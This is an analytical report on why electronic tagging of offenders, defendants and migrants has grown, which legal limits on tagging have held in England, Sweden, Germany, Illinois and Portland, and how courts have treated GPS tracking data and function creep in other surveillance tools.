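Prison overcrowding is the best-supported explanation for the growth of tagging in England and Wales since 2024, because ministers' stated reasons, the timing and the design of the release schemes all point to it. There is also good evidence that a notorious crime can lead to broader tagging laws, at least in South Korea. Newer devices clearly made some uses possible, but years of failed GPS plans show that the technology was not enough to expand tagging on its own.

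Low cost is a weaker explanation. It probably helped tagging spread, but it doesn't explain the switch to more expensive devices. Suppliers certainly have a financial interest in tagging, but it is only plausible that they, or the tag's reputation for leniency, influence how many people authorities tag.

Judges' fear of blame in everyday decisions is another plausible reason, and court records could test it. If it matters, then in the weeks after a widely reported crime by someone released without a tag, judges should tag more of the defendants they would normally release, even though those defendants are no more dangerous than before.

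## Which limits on who can be tagged have held?

Most rules restricting who can be tagged have done little to hold numbers down for long. England loosened its main rule for bail in 2026. Illinois requires judges to reconsider tags every 60 days, but they mostly treat this as a formality. A limit on new devices in Portland, Oregon, coincided with a steep fall in tagging that did not last. Rules based on a prison sentence the person has already received, like those in Sweden and Germany, have survived better.

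### England's substitution test

A substitution test lets a court tag someone only if the alternative is custody. Parliament added one to the *Bail Act 1976* in November 2008. Before tagging an adult on bail, a court had to be satisfied that it would otherwise refuse bail, and that monitoring was available in the area. If the court thought an untagged curfew would be enough, it couldn't add a tag.

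Whether a defendant would otherwise be refused bail is the right question for preventing net-widening, but the judge who wants the tag also answers it. A judge who would have released the defendant without a tag can say that they were going to refuse bail, and this would be very hard to disprove.

The test also sets no maximum number of tags. When more defendants are at risk of being held before trial, courts can lawfully tag more of them. In June 2025 prisons held 17,701 people awaiting trial or sentence, the highest June figure in at least 50 years, according to the government's remand factsheet for the *Sentencing Bill* (2025). The 15% rise in bail tags over the following eight months occurred while the test was fully in force.

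### What changed in March 2026

Since 22 March 2026, courts have been able to tag some defendants who would get bail anyway. They are those likely to receive a suspended sentence, a prison term they serve only if they reoffend or break its conditions.

This change follows from two other parts of the Sentencing Act. The new presumption in favour of suspending short prison terms means fewer defendants face immediate prison. The Act also gives courts fewer grounds for refusing bail to people with no real prospect of immediate prison. But if a court has to grant bail anyway, a tag does not replace custody, so the old test would have ruled it out. The Ministry of Justice's *Circular No. 2026/01* (2026) says a tag no longer has to replace custody for this group. The government's factsheet describes the tags as "extra safeguards" for people courts would now release.

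Lawyers have described the new section in opposite ways. Peters (2026), in *The Sentencing Act 2026*, an article for the law firm Olliers, presents it as a relaxation. Her article follows the ministry's circular almost word for word, so it is not independent support for the ministry's reading. *Changes to the Bail Act 1976 (from 22 March 2026)*, by the barristers' chambers 25 Bedford Row, calls the section a presumption against tagging.

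Section 44 of the Sentencing Act relaxes the rule on tagging. The old rule allowed only one justification for a tag, and the new section keeps that justification and adds others. Like the old rule, section 44 is a kind of presumption against tagging, because it says a court "may not impose electronic monitoring requirements" unless it meets certain conditions.

For offences that the Crown Court can try, a court can now tag a defendant if it has substantial grounds for believing that, without the tag, they would miss court, offend on bail or interfere with witnesses. For minor offences that only magistrates can try, the defendant must also have missed court before, have been on bail at the time of the alleged offence, or have been arrested over their bail in the current case.

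| Likely outcome of the case | When a court can tag an adult on bail |
|---|---|
| A real prospect of immediate prison | Only if it would otherwise refuse bail |
| A real prospect of a suspended sentence, but not of immediate prison | If it would otherwise refuse bail, or if it finds one of the new risk grounds |
| No real prospect of either | Only if it would otherwise refuse bail |

Courts need a stronger reason to tag a defendant facing a fine than one facing a suspended sentence. The new section covers only defendants who have both "no real prospect" of immediate prison and "a real prospect" of a suspended sentence. A defendant who will probably be fined meets only the first condition, and so stays under the old test. 25 Bedford Row suggests that meeting either condition is enough, because requiring both would be duplication, but the example of the fine shows that the conditions are different.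 The chambers also say that the section applies only after conviction, but its text covers people "accused or convicted".

It is less clear how many more people will be tagged because of the change. The main new ground for tagging closely resembles the usual reason for refusing bail, which is that the court has substantial grounds for believing the defendant would abscond, offend or interfere with witnesses. Before March, a court with those fears could often have jailed the defendant, so it could also have tagged them. Ministers can fairly say that many of these people are better off with a tag than they would have been under the old law. But a judge no longer has to be willing to jail someone before tagging them, which should make it easier to order a tag in doubtful cases.

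Ministry of Justice figures do not yet show the effect. The number of people tagged on court bail fell slightly between March and May 2026, before the data clean-up, and rose by only 90 between June and September. The ministry's estimate of growth in bail tags starts in 2027, so these months are a poor test of it.

International standards put little pressure on England to keep the old rule. In 2014 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of which Britain is a member, recommended that states set out in law how they use electronic tags, keep that use proportionate to the offence, and review it regularly. It also warned against net-widening before trial. The recommendation is not binding, and it has not stopped tagging in England and Wales from growing.

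### Sweden: sentence first, tag second

Under a law Sweden passed in 1994, a court first sentences the offender to prison, and the offender can then apply to the prison and probation service to serve the term at home on a tag. Applicants need somewhere to live and something to do during the day, such as a job or a course, and must stay off alcohol and drugs. Because the prison sentence comes first, the service doesn't have to ask judges what they would have done without a tag, or guess whether the applicant would otherwise have been free.

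Under this design, tagging could still spread to offenders who would once have received probation. A judge might instead impose a short prison term, expecting the offender to serve it at home. But the judge would be taking a risk, because the service might refuse the application or send the person to prison for breaking the rules.

Sweden's scheme began as a trial in a few districts for sentences of up to two months. It went national in 1997, for sentences of up to three months, and by the late 1990s several thousand people a year were serving their sentences on a tag. Sweden raised the limit to six months in 2005. The scheme came to cover longer sentences as it became established, but it remained open only to people who had been sentenced to prison.

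A scheme of this kind can also shrink when fewer people are in custody, as Salt Lake City's did in 2020. That scheme lets people jailed for minor, non-violent offences finish their sentences at home. Under a looser rule, officials could have tagged the people they released outright.

### Germany's narrow group

Germany tags very few people, although its main rule does not require the tag to replace anything. Since 2011, its criminal code has let courts tag people who have served their full sentence. In general, the sentence must have been at least three years, for a crime on a list of serious, mostly violent or sexual offences. The court must also see a risk of further such crimes and consider the tag necessary to prevent them. By the late 2010s, only about a hundred people were wearing a tag at any time.

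Indefinite detention was a realistic alternative to the tag for some of this group, even though they had finished their prison terms. Parliament introduced the tag in a reform that also restricted preventive detention, which lets the state hold dangerous offenders after their sentences end. Without that alternative, tagging people who have finished their prison terms would fail the substitution test.

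The rule must explain part of the low number, because few people serve a long sentence for a serious crime in full. But German officials were reluctant to use tags even where the rule did not apply. In 2000, the state of Hesse began tagging people on probation and defendants awaiting trial, but most other states did not follow. A country with the same criminal code, but with judges and ministers more willing to use tags, would probably have found other ways to tag people.

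Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the tagging law in December 2020 after two men challenged their GPS tags, so the narrow limits on who can be tagged did not come from the court. It accepted that the tags seriously intruded on the men's privacy but found this justified by the need to protect other people from grave crimes. In 2017, Parliament, worried about terrorism, had already widened the group that could be tagged by adding extremist offenders and requiring only a two-year sentence for them.

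As in South Korea, lists of offences have been easy to extend elsewhere. In Cook County, Illinois, the chief judge's office began a GPS programme in 2009 for people charged with breaking protection orders, after a state law authorised such tags. In 2012 it began monitoring curfews for people on probation or awaiting trial. Chicago Appleseed reports that by June 2025 the programme was tagging more than 2,500 people, and that gun possession accounted for almost a third of its cases. By contrast, the New South Wales Parliament's *Bail Amendment (Ban on Private Electronic Monitoring) Bill 2025* (2025), as introduced, would allow tags on bail only for serious domestic violence offences.

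### Sixty-day reviews in Illinois

Illinois restricted tags in the Pretrial Fairness Act, the law that abolished money bail in September 2023. The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4103* (2025), a bill to end sentence credit for home detention, reprints the rules. A judge can order a tag only if nothing less restrictive would get the defendant to court or protect an identifiable person from an imminent threat of serious physical harm. The judge must put the reasons on record, review the order every 60 days, and remove the tag if something less restrictive would now be enough.

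The reviews could have made a large difference, because cases in Cook County are so slow. The median felony case that went to trial lasted 22 months, long enough for about 11 reviews. If each review ended tagging for one wearer in ten, fewer than a third of the people tagged at the start of such a case would still be tagged at the end.

Chicago Appleseed, which campaigns against tagging, says judges are not holding substantive or systematic reviews. It says they rarely start reviews themselves and often treat them as formalities. These findings draw on interviews with 17 people in late 2023, including defence lawyers and people who had been tagged, but no judges. Still, defence lawyers are well placed to know whether these hearings happen.

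The number of people on tags in Cook County fell in the months after September 2023, but by the end of 2024 it had returned to its earlier level. In June 2025 it was almost 3,700, well below the peak of more than 5,000 in 2021. That peak came during the pandemic, so the fall since then can't all be due to the Act.

The end of money bail may have worked against the limits on tags. In July 2021, 2,821 of the 3,357 people in the sheriff's tagging programme had also paid a bond to get out of jail, according to Chicago Appleseed's *10 Facts about Pretrial Electronic Monitoring in Cook County*. Judges can no longer ask for money, so a nervous judge may rely more on the tag.

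It is also unclear whether judges apply the entry rule strictly. Chicago Appleseed did not evaluate the rule. For *Changing Landscapes*, Segal, Johnson and colleagues (2026) sent volunteers to watch detention hearings at Chicago's main criminal courthouse in May and June 2025. About 30% of defendants had risk scores low enough to suggest release with limited conditions, but judges jailed or tagged 80% of them. Prosecutors had asked for jail in all of these cases, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary defendants, and the 80% figure combines jail and tags. A defendant with a low score could also still be a threat to a particular person. But it is hard to believe that so many defendants with low scores needed to be jailed or tagged.

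The same law's limit on escape charges worked much better. Prosecutors can now charge someone on a tag with escape only if the person meant to evade prosecution, and Chicago Appleseed found that this greatly reduced the number of charges. A defence lawyer can contest a charge that lacks evidence of intent. But if a judge skips a 60-day review, the statute sets no penalty and the tag does not automatically expire, although defendants can appeal against their conditions.

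California's rule for young people is a little firmer. OC Probation's *Continuous Electronic Monitoring with GPS* (2025) explains that if a young person is tagged for more than 30 days, the court must hold a hearing every 30 days to make sure the tagging does not last an unreasonable time. Requiring a hearing makes missed reviews easier to notice, but a judge could still treat the hearing as a formality. Chicago Appleseed wants Illinois to add maximum times on a tag and automatic steps towards lighter conditions for people who behave well, neither of which would depend on a judge deciding to reopen the case.

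### Portland's limit on devices

Multnomah County, which includes Portland, limited the number of devices rather than the kinds of people who could wear them. Zhang and colleagues report that in 2020 the county capped devices for new cases at nine a month, down from as many as 29. The number of people on tags fell from 106 in mid-2019 to 47 in mid-2020.

A cap of this size could produce such a fall. If people stay on tags for the same average time, cutting new devices from about 24 a month to nine would eventually reduce the number of wearers by 62%, and the actual fall was 56%. But the district attorney was also cutting arrests and releasing more people at the time, so the county may have had fewer people to tag.

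Multnomah County says its Department of Community Justice cut its use of electronic monitoring from between 19 and 29 devices a month to between two and nine. In *Department of Community Justice (DCJ) Officials Share Report of Electronic Monitoring*, the department's director, Erika Preuitt, attributes the reduction largely to fear of spreading COVID-19. She was also worried about racial disparities, since Black people made up 36% of those tagged after their cases were decided but 21% of people in the county's justice system. She planned to study the disparities before deciding whether to return to the old rate.

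The county reports 1,211 monitoring units in 2019, but at 29 devices a month it would have issued at most 348 in a year. The monthly figure may cover only part of the programme, or the annual one may count some people several times.

Tagging in the county later grew again. Multnomah County's *Adult Electronic Monitoring FY 2024 Proposed* reports that the programme served 533 adults in the 2022 financial year. The county's *Adult Electronic Monitoring FY 2025 Adopted* reports 669 for the next year, although the county had budgeted for 325. The county's *Adult Electronic Monitoring FY 2026 Adopted* gives 708 for 2024 and an estimate of 650 for 2025. These are yearly totals, so they can't be compared with the 106 and 47 people tagged on a single day. But a rise of a third in two years suggests that the county either dropped the limit or stopped applying it to much of the programme. The department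 had set the limit itself, so it could relax it without changing any law.

New York City also had few devices, but it hardly used them, so the small supply did not limit how many people it tagged. Zhang and colleagues give more weight to a 2019 state law that banned local governments from spending public money on private tagging services. They say the law effectively blocked expansion across the state.

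Some small and medium-sized American counties stopped tagging even though no law limited it. Officials told Zhang and colleagues that tagging was expensive, created a "huge amount of liability" and produced frequent false alarms. Other counties avoid much of the cost by charging the people they tag, which also removes a reason to tag fewer people.

### Why some limits lasted

England changed its substitution test because of prison overcrowding. The government expected to be short of 9,500 prison places by early 2028 and wanted courts to hold fewer people before trial. Parliament exempted the cases where the government most wanted to use tags, but the test still applies to most other adults on bail. In Portland, the limit weakened once the emergency that had prompted it was over. Illinois has kept its review rule, perhaps partly because it requires judges to do so little in practice.

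The longer-lasting rules depend on facts that other people can check, such as whether a Swedish applicant has received a prison sentence or how long a German offender has served. By contrast, nobody can check whether an English judge would really have refused bail. Lawmakers can still expand checkable rules, as they did in Sweden and Germany by changing the sentence lengths, but they have to do it openly.

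This comparison rests on only a few places. Germany's caution about tagging probably helped to produce both its strict rule and its low number of people tagged, so the same rule might achieve much less in a country whose officials are keen on tags.

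## What have courts and regulators done about constant tracking and its data?

Courts in the United States and Britain have freed some people from GPS tags. More often, they have told the authorities to give better reasons for a tag or to explain its rules more clearly, and tagging has continued. American courts have mostly let police search tag data for suspects in unrelated crimes.

### Is a tag a search?

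The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bans unreasonable searches, so it protects someone wearing a tag only if tagging counts as a search. If it does, the government must be able to show that the search is reasonable.

North Carolina ordered Torrey Grady to wear a satellite tag for life because his convictions for sexual offences, from 1997 and 2006, made him a repeat offender under state law. He had already finished his sentences. The state's courts held that the tag was not a search because the monitoring programme was civil rather than criminal. In *Torrey Dale Grady v. North Carolina* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court threw out that judgment and held that a state conducts a search when it attaches a device to someone's body, without consent, to track their movements. UNC School of Government's *Smith's Criminal Case Compendium* quotes the Court's comparison with a building inspector,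 whose visit to a home is a search even if it is only a safety check.

The justices did not decide whether this search was reasonable, because the state courts had not yet considered the question (Willamette Law Online, *Grady v. North Carolina*, 2015). North Carolina's courts took another four years to settle it.

### Is the tracking proportionate?

Courts decide whether a tag is reasonable by weighing its intrusion on the wearer's privacy against what it achieves for the government. In August 2019 North Carolina's Supreme Court ruled for Grady. The state had argued that lifelong tracking deters crime and helps the police catch offenders, but according to Midpage's summary of *State v. Grady*, the state offered no empirical evidence that the programme worked on people like him.

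A lower court had already ruled in Grady's favour, but only in his own case. The Supreme Court extended the ruling to everyone whom the state tagged solely because they were repeat offenders and who was no longer on probation, parole or other supervision, according to Markham's *Satellite-Based Monitoring Is Unconstitutional for All Unsupervised Recidivists*. The Associated Press reported that about 475 people could be affected.

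Massachusetts has gone further in requiring a decision about each person. State law required certain sex offenders to wear a GPS tag throughout probation. In 2019 the state's highest court, the Supreme Judicial Court, ruled that a judge must first decide whether the tag is reasonable for the individual. The court has since added that judges must consider how long the tag will stay on, and that this may be less than the full probation term, according to Kim (2026), in *Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court Announces Duration of GPS Monitoring Must Be Considered*.

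The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court is stricter about tagging people awaiting trial, who are legally innocent. *Commonwealth v. Eric Norman*, decided in 2020, concerned a man facing drug and driving charges. A judge had released Norman on condition that he wear a GPS tag and stay out of Boston. The bail law that applied to him allowed conditions for only two purposes, getting him to court and protecting witnesses. Keeping him out of Boston was unlikely to help get him to a Boston court, and a drug charge like his probably involved no victims or civilian witnesses. The law did not allow conditions meant to prevent crime in general, so the court ruled the tag unconstitutional.

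The judges also described how the tag makes the wearer stand out in public, and how a lost signal can force someone to leave work and walk around outside until it returns. On an average day, 34% of the people on GPS monitoring in Massachusetts set off an alert.

This test depends on the evidence prosecutors bring. The court found no sign that a tag would make Norman more likely to attend court, but a prosecutor could now cite Rivera's Chicago study, which found that tagging reduced missed court dates. In *Benjamin Tariri vs. Commonwealth* (2025), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld a bail tag because prosecutors had given specific reasons why it would help ensure that Tariri appeared, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Appeals* (2025).

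Judges sometimes find a justification for tracking that prosecutors missed. In *Commonwealth vs. Anthony Govan* (2025), a Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court case, the defendant had allegedly threatened to shoot his ex-wife's family and fired a gun near her and her daughter. He was released on a GPS tag and ordered to stay away from her, but the prosecution did not know her address, so nobody could program an exclusion zone into the device. Both sides treated this as a serious weakness in the argument for the tag. The judges replied that the tag would still deter him from approaching her, because the authorities could check where he had been. That is plausible, and the alleged threats were grave, but courts could make a similar argument for tagging any defendant ordered to stay away from someone.

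### Does agreeing to a tag count as consent?

People often sign a form accepting the tag, and governments argue that this consent makes the search lawful. Norman had signed a form stating that his location data was "not private and confidential". The Massachusetts judges gave his signature no weight, because he would presumably have gone to jail if he had refused.

Federal appeal judges in the Ninth Circuit were more receptive in *Simon v. City and County of San Francisco* (2025). San Francisco's sheriff runs the city's tagging programme for people awaiting trial. To join, defendants had to let any police officer search them, their home and their car at any time without a warrant, and let the sheriff share their location data with other agencies.

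According to the complaint, defendants first heard of these rules at the office of the private company that fitted the tags, with no lawyer present. If they refused to sign, they went back to jail. Three defendants sued in 2022. In May 2023, after talks with the sheriff's office, the local court began reading the conditions aloud at bail hearings and asking defendants whether they had consulted their lawyer and agreed to the conditions.

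Two of the three appeal judges thought the new procedure was probably lawful. They held that consent given with a lawyer present, after a judge had considered the person's circumstances, greatly reduced the privacy a defendant could expect, but they did not treat consent as sufficient by itself. An earlier Ninth Circuit decision had warned that if courts could require consent to searches as a condition of release, everyone's expectation of privacy would keep shrinking.

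Both views have some merit. Many people would sensibly choose a tag over a cell, and a court that ignored their choice entirely could leave some of them in jail. But choosing a tag over jail doesn't show that a defendant wants to let the police search their home, because the sheriff offered the tag and the searches as a package. In one hearing, the judge would rather have left out the search condition but imposed it because the sheriff required it for everyone on a tag. Another judge told a defendant that "it's not the Court that's imposing" the condition. The dissenting appeal judge, Salvador Mendoza, argued that the sheriff had taken over a decision that belonged to the courts.

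Consent is also a much weaker justification for tagging when the judge would have released the person anyway. That person gives up their privacy to avoid jail, even though they would not have been jailed without the tag.

### Can police search the data for other crimes?

Norman, Govan and the San Francisco case all involved police using tag data to investigate new crimes. In Norman's case, two men had robbed a home in Medford, Massachusetts, and police had no suspect. They asked the probation service whether anyone on a GPS tag had been there at the time, and the data pointed to Norman. Because the tag was unconstitutional, the court threw out the location data and did not decide whether police could have used data from a lawful tag.

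A court answered part of that question in Govan's case. At about 1:30 one morning in August 2020, people in two parked cars exchanged gunfire in Boston. Six days later, a detective emailed the probation service to ask which people wearing tags had been nearby during a 20-minute period. The service named five people. Govan's movements seemed to fit the shooting, so the detective obtained an hour of his data, which showed his position, speed and direction each minute.

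The judges accepted that looking at the data was a separate event from fitting the tag and served a different purpose. They also called the shooting inquiry the result of a "hunch". But they ruled that looking at the data was not a search, so police needed no warrant. They reasoned that Govan knew the tag recorded his movements and that he could lose his bail if he committed a new crime, and that an hour of data shows only one journey, which reveals little about how a person lives. The judges did not decide whether longer or repeated checks would be a search.

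EFF, a digital rights group that supported Govan's side, had argued that police need a warrant to use tracking data for a completely different purpose. This would be a purpose limit, a rule that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another. The Massachusetts court did not adopt this limit, and most American courts that have considered the question let police use the data. The table draws partly on UNC School of Government's *Warrantless Review of Electronic Monitoring Data*.

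| Place and year | Whose data | What police can do without a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts, 2019 | People on probation | Compare stored locations with the times and places of suspected crimes, even after probation ends |
| New Mexico, 2022 | People awaiting trial | Get data on a one-page form if they reasonably suspect it will help; immediate access only for serious violent crimes, arrest warrants or credible threats |
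| North Carolina, 2024 | People under supervision after prison | Retrieve location data |
| San Francisco, 2025 | People awaiting trial | Get data from the sheriff, if a judge has considered the individual case and the defendant has agreed |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | People awaiting trial | Check who was near a crime over 20 minutes, then one person's movements over an hour |

New Mexico's rule, written by the state legislature, comes closest to limiting what tracking data can be used for. It still permits reuse, but it specifies which investigations justify giving officers immediate access.

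In San Francisco, police requests to the sheriff for tag data rose from four in 2019 to 41 in 2020 and 179 in 2021, according to figures from the plaintiffs that Law360 reported. The plaintiffs' lawyers at the ACLU of Northern California say police could follow a particular wearer or run a "virtual sweep" for anyone wearing a tag near a crime. Until 2023 this looked much like function creep in Koops's sense, because a programme for supervising defendants was turning into a source of suspects, and judges were not telling defendants about it when they ordered the tag. The new warning made the practice open, and so less like creep, but did not reduce it.

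The Ninth Circuit majority justified sharing tracking data with police partly by the need to solve crimes quickly. The plaintiffs had pointed out that San Francisco police can usually get a warrant within five to ten minutes. Speed could still matter during a chase, but it is a poor reason to skip the warrant when a detective asks for the data six days after a shooting.

The better argument for the police is that they often could not get a warrant. Nothing linked Norman to the Medford robbery before the tag data did, so the police had no probable cause to search his records. Strictly limiting tag data to its original purpose would prevent some sweeps of people who have done nothing, but it would also let some armed robbers escape. In Govan's case, the sweep also gave the detective the names and rough movements of four other people.

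Immigration data raises the same problem. EFF describes government documents suggesting that ICE might keep data from its monitoring programme for up to 75 years. In one case, ICE used location data from an office in Manassas, Virginia, to arrest 40 people.

### Britain's rulings on tagged migrants

In summer 2022 the Home Office began a pilot that put GPS tags on up to 600 migrants who had arrived in the UK by unauthorised routes. The campaign group Privacy International complained, and Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), took action on 1 March 2024. The ICO (2024) found that the Home Office had not properly assessed how far the tracking intruded on the migrants' privacy, and had not clearly told them what data it was collecting or why.

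By then the pilot had been over for two months. The Home Office still had the data and could still use it and share it with other organisations, according to the regulator's enforcement entry, *Home Office* (ICO). The regulator ordered the department to update its policies, its guidance on access and the information it gives people about the stored data. It also warned that tracking anyone else on the same basis would break the law. The Home Office rejected the finding that it had failed to address the privacy risks, according to Trendall's *Home Office asylum seeker ankle tag-monitoring pilot 'highly intrusive', watchdog finds* (2024).

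The courts have considered the wider use of tags on immigration bail. In *R (on the application of Nelson) v Secretary of State* (2024), a man facing deportation argued in the Upper Tribunal that his GPS tag breached his right to private life. He had worn it for 18 months and the authorities had never found him in breach of bail, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Upper Tribunal gives judgment in first challenge to Home Office policy*. Two months later the High Court considered the cases of four more people and found that the Home Office had acted unlawfully in several respects, as EIN's *High Court finds Home Office’s electronic monitoring of migrants on immigration bail* (2024) reports. Officials had not properly considered each person's circumstances or justified the tags. They had also failed to carry out reviews due every three months, according to *High Court finds widespread unlawfulness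 in Government's electronic tagging regime* by BID, a charity that gave evidence in the case.

Privacy International's *Two court judgments, one regulatory decision* describes the three decisions as serious blows to the policy's legality. But a department can correct the faults the High Court identified while continuing to tag people. It can hold the reviews on time and write down its reasons.

It is unclear how these rulings affected the number of people monitored. The Ministry of Justice's current series starts in June 2025, a year after the last ruling, and the number of immigration cases has changed little since then. Tagging may have fallen just after the rulings, but the programme continued. The totals also include handheld devices, so the Home Office could have moved some people off ankle tags without changing the count.

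An earlier defeat in court also did little to stop the Home Office from imposing curfews. In *Gedi, Regina (on The Application of) v Secretary of State*, a man facing deportation challenged a curfew enforced with a tag. Statewatch's *Unlawful imposition of curfews on migrants overturned by courts* (2016) reports that the courts overturned such curfews because the law the Home Office relied on did not authorise them. In another man's case, officials then detained him and immediately released him on bail, which let them impose a curfew under a different power.

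### When monitoring stopped

North Carolina's 2019 decision had the clearest effect on the number of people tracked. Grady and about 500 others were no longer subject to tracking, according to Campbell Law Observer's *Tracking the Recent Decisions in North Carolina’s Satellite-Based Monitoring Jurisprudence*. The court had ruled out tagging a whole category of people for life, so officials could not fix the problem with better paperwork or longer hearings. But Grady's monitoring had begun in May 2013, more than six years earlier. The same court later upheld the programme for another group of offenders. Robertson reports for the Associated Press that Chief Justice Paul Newby stressed that these offenders get a hearing first and, starting a year after their sentence, can ask for the tracking to end.

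In February 2024 the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted an injunction against the data sharing in San Francisco's tagging programme and limited the searches. That September it told the sheriff to stop insisting on searches that the local judges thought unnecessary. The sheriff refused to run a less strict programme and stopped new enrolments for a time, though no judge had ordered a halt. He argued that tagging might reduce the jail population, but the plaintiffs produced evidence that it had fallen since he stopped enrolling people. Other factors could have caused the fall, but it suggests that the city was not about to run out of jail space.

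The April 2025 appeal ruling suspended the September order, so the sheriff could resume tagging on his own terms. It also lifted the ban on sharing data for everyone who had joined under the new procedure. The ban still covered people who had joined under the old procedure, but there were only four of them by the time of the appeal hearing. The Ninth Circuit then refused to rehear the case. The plaintiffs can continue in the lower court. A defendant with unusual facts may have a better chance, because these plaintiffs had to show that the rules were unlawful in every case.

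A few people have also come off tags in individual cases. In Colorado, a federal judge found that ICE had a pattern of arresting people without good reason to think they would flee, and let two plaintiffs remove their ankle monitors, according to Deseret News' *Judge issues preliminary injunction in favor of Brazilian immigrant detained last June* (2025). In Britain, the High Court's order in *KX -v- Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025) records that the Home Office had decided to end the claimant's monitoring in October 2024.

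Rulings may also keep some people from being tagged at all, and nobody counts these cases. After Norman's case, some Massachusetts judges presumably decided against tags they would once have ordered automatically. The people spared could outnumber all the successful claimants, but checking this would require court records from before and after the ruling.

### The challenge to ICE's memo

The largest pending American case is *M.O. v. Helland*, a class action over ICE's June 2025 memo on ankle monitors. In a complaint dated 26 June 2026, the plaintiffs argue that the memo breaks immigration law and ICE's own regulations, which require a decision about each person. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project, they also rely on the constitutional right to due process and on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules. The Amica Center says the plaintiffs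 want the court to strike down the policy and restore individual decisions.

A single judge's decision may do little to restrain ICE. In a related case, an immigration judge ordered the release of a detainee known as N.N. on bond, with no other conditions. ICE did not appeal. It scheduled an appointment with N.N. and fitted an ankle monitor there, according to RFK Human Rights, one of the groups behind the class action.

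Kocher's update on the Helland case in late September 2026 mentions no ruling. The plaintiffs sued a year after the memo, when ICE had already greatly expanded its use of ankle monitors. If the plaintiffs win, ICE could probably keep many of the monitors by giving reasons for each one. But officers would have to justify the device to people who had attended every appointment for years, and might often struggle to find a reason.

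## Do other monitoring tools spread in the same way?

Some do, including police DNA databases and cameras that read number plates. Others have stayed close to their original purpose, or have shrunk after a court, legislature or city council stepped in. Nobody knows which outcome is more common, because writers on the subject mostly study tools that have already spread.

### Why lists of function creep can mislead

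In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) examined function creep in forensic DNA databases, mainly in Norway, which had expanded its database considerably in September 2008. They used government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews. This is a good way to find out how a system spreads, but it can't show how often systems spread, because they would have had little to write about if the database had never changed.

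Suppose governments introduced 1,000 monitoring tools and 50 of them spread. A writer could fill a book with those 50. The writer could publish the same book if 900 had spread, so readers couldn't tell from the book whether 50 or 900 did.

Kornweitz's essay for the AI Now Institute treats function creep as normal for algorithmic systems and cites a warning that the risk exists whenever anyone holds data. The warning may well be right, but function creep could still be rare.

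Lists of abandoned tools have the same problem. In August 2026 the Institute for Justice, an American law firm that opposes warrantless use of number-plate readers, launched a database of cancelled contracts. *Institute for Justice Unveils New Database* (King, 2026) presents it as a sign of growing backlash. *LAPD Drops Flock Safety Contract as Backlash Against AI Surveillance Grows Nationwide* (Curl, 2026) cites an American Civil Liberties Union count of more than 55 localities that left Flock Safety, a large supplier of these cameras, within a year. But Flock had cameras in more than 4,000 communities, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *License plate camera company halts cooperation with federal agencies*, so only about 1.4% had left.

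### DNA databases

The UK's police DNA database opened in 1995. The police could keep the profiles of convicted people indefinitely, but had to destroy the DNA of anyone who ended up without a conviction or caution. A 2001 law let them keep DNA from anyone charged with a qualifying offence, and a 2003 law extended this to anyone arrested for one, from the age of ten. The database grew from about 737,000 profiles in 2000 to 5.6 million in 2008, some of them duplicates, according to Skinner and Wienroth, in *Was this an ending?*

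Parliament passed each of these laws, so most of the growth was open expansion rather than function creep as Koops defines it. In 2008 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that indefinitely keeping the DNA of unconvicted people violated their right to private life. Between December 2012 and September 2013 the government destroyed about 7.75 million samples and deleted about 1.77 million profiles.

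This was a much larger retreat than any court has forced on tagging. As in North Carolina's tagging case, the judges had objected to the treatment of a whole category of people. The government also began destroying every sample once the laboratory had used it to produce a profile, a string of numbers for identifying the person. A sample contains all of a person's genetic information, so destroying it rules out many future uses. The database survived, and Skinner and Wienroth argue that the deletions helped secure its future.

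In the United States, immigration authorities have become a major source of DNA for the police. The national criminal database held 23,212 profiles of immigration detainees in August 2016 and 3,345,692 in December 2025, according to Georgetown Law's *Raiding the Genome* (2024) and its later updates. Nearly a million of those were added in the final year. The growth followed a 2020 change in federal rules. Detainees' profiles now make up more than 17% of the index that police search when they find DNA at a crime scene, up from about 0.2%.

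Dahl and Sætnan attribute this kind of spread partly to inventive users and partly to changes in what people find acceptable once a technology is in place. Bøge and Lauritsen, who studied Denmark's DNA database, stress how much work such spread can take. In 2005 seven European countries signed a treaty to let their police search one another's DNA databases automatically. Important parts of the treaty became EU law in 2008, and the network was due to be running by August 2011. But some countries had no database, others recorded different parts of the genome, which made false matches more likely, and much of the software was incompatible. These problems delayed the network, which was still only partly working five years after the deadline.

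### Streetlights in San Diego

In 2016 San Diego agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with sensors, which were supposed to help people avoid traffic and find parking. The city's sustainability department proposed them. The council approved the deal without asking how the sensors could be used for surveillance, according to Tech Policy Press' *San Diego Street Smarts and Surveillance*. The contract gave the supplier ownership of the processed data and gave city agencies access to the underlying data.

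It took the police more than a year to realise that about 3,000 of the lights contained cameras. *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026), a San Diego Union-Tribune article reposted by PANA, a group that campaigned against the cameras, reports that the police began using the footage in 2018, notably to investigate a fatal shooting. This is probably the clearest function creep of these cases, since a traffic system became a police tool before the council had considered whether it should. The results weren't all bad for civil liberties, since the footage also helped to convict a sheriff's deputy who had shot dead a fleeing man.

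In September 2020, after a public backlash, the mayor ordered the sensors and cameras turned off until the city had a law on surveillance technology. The law that followed requires approval and then yearly evaluation of tools ranging from body cameras to social media monitoring, according to Cities Today. Those evaluations could help with the selection problem, because they would cover tools that stayed the same as well as tools that spread. But no existing tool had completed the review process when the city extended the deadline to 2026.

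The cameras came back in a more openly intrusive form in August 2023, when the council approved 500 streetlight cameras with plate readers. The San Diego Police Department's *SDPD Receives City Council Approval to Use Smart Streetlight* (2023) stated that they were for investigating crimes. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026) reports that a majority of the council voted to keep the contract as late as mid-2026.

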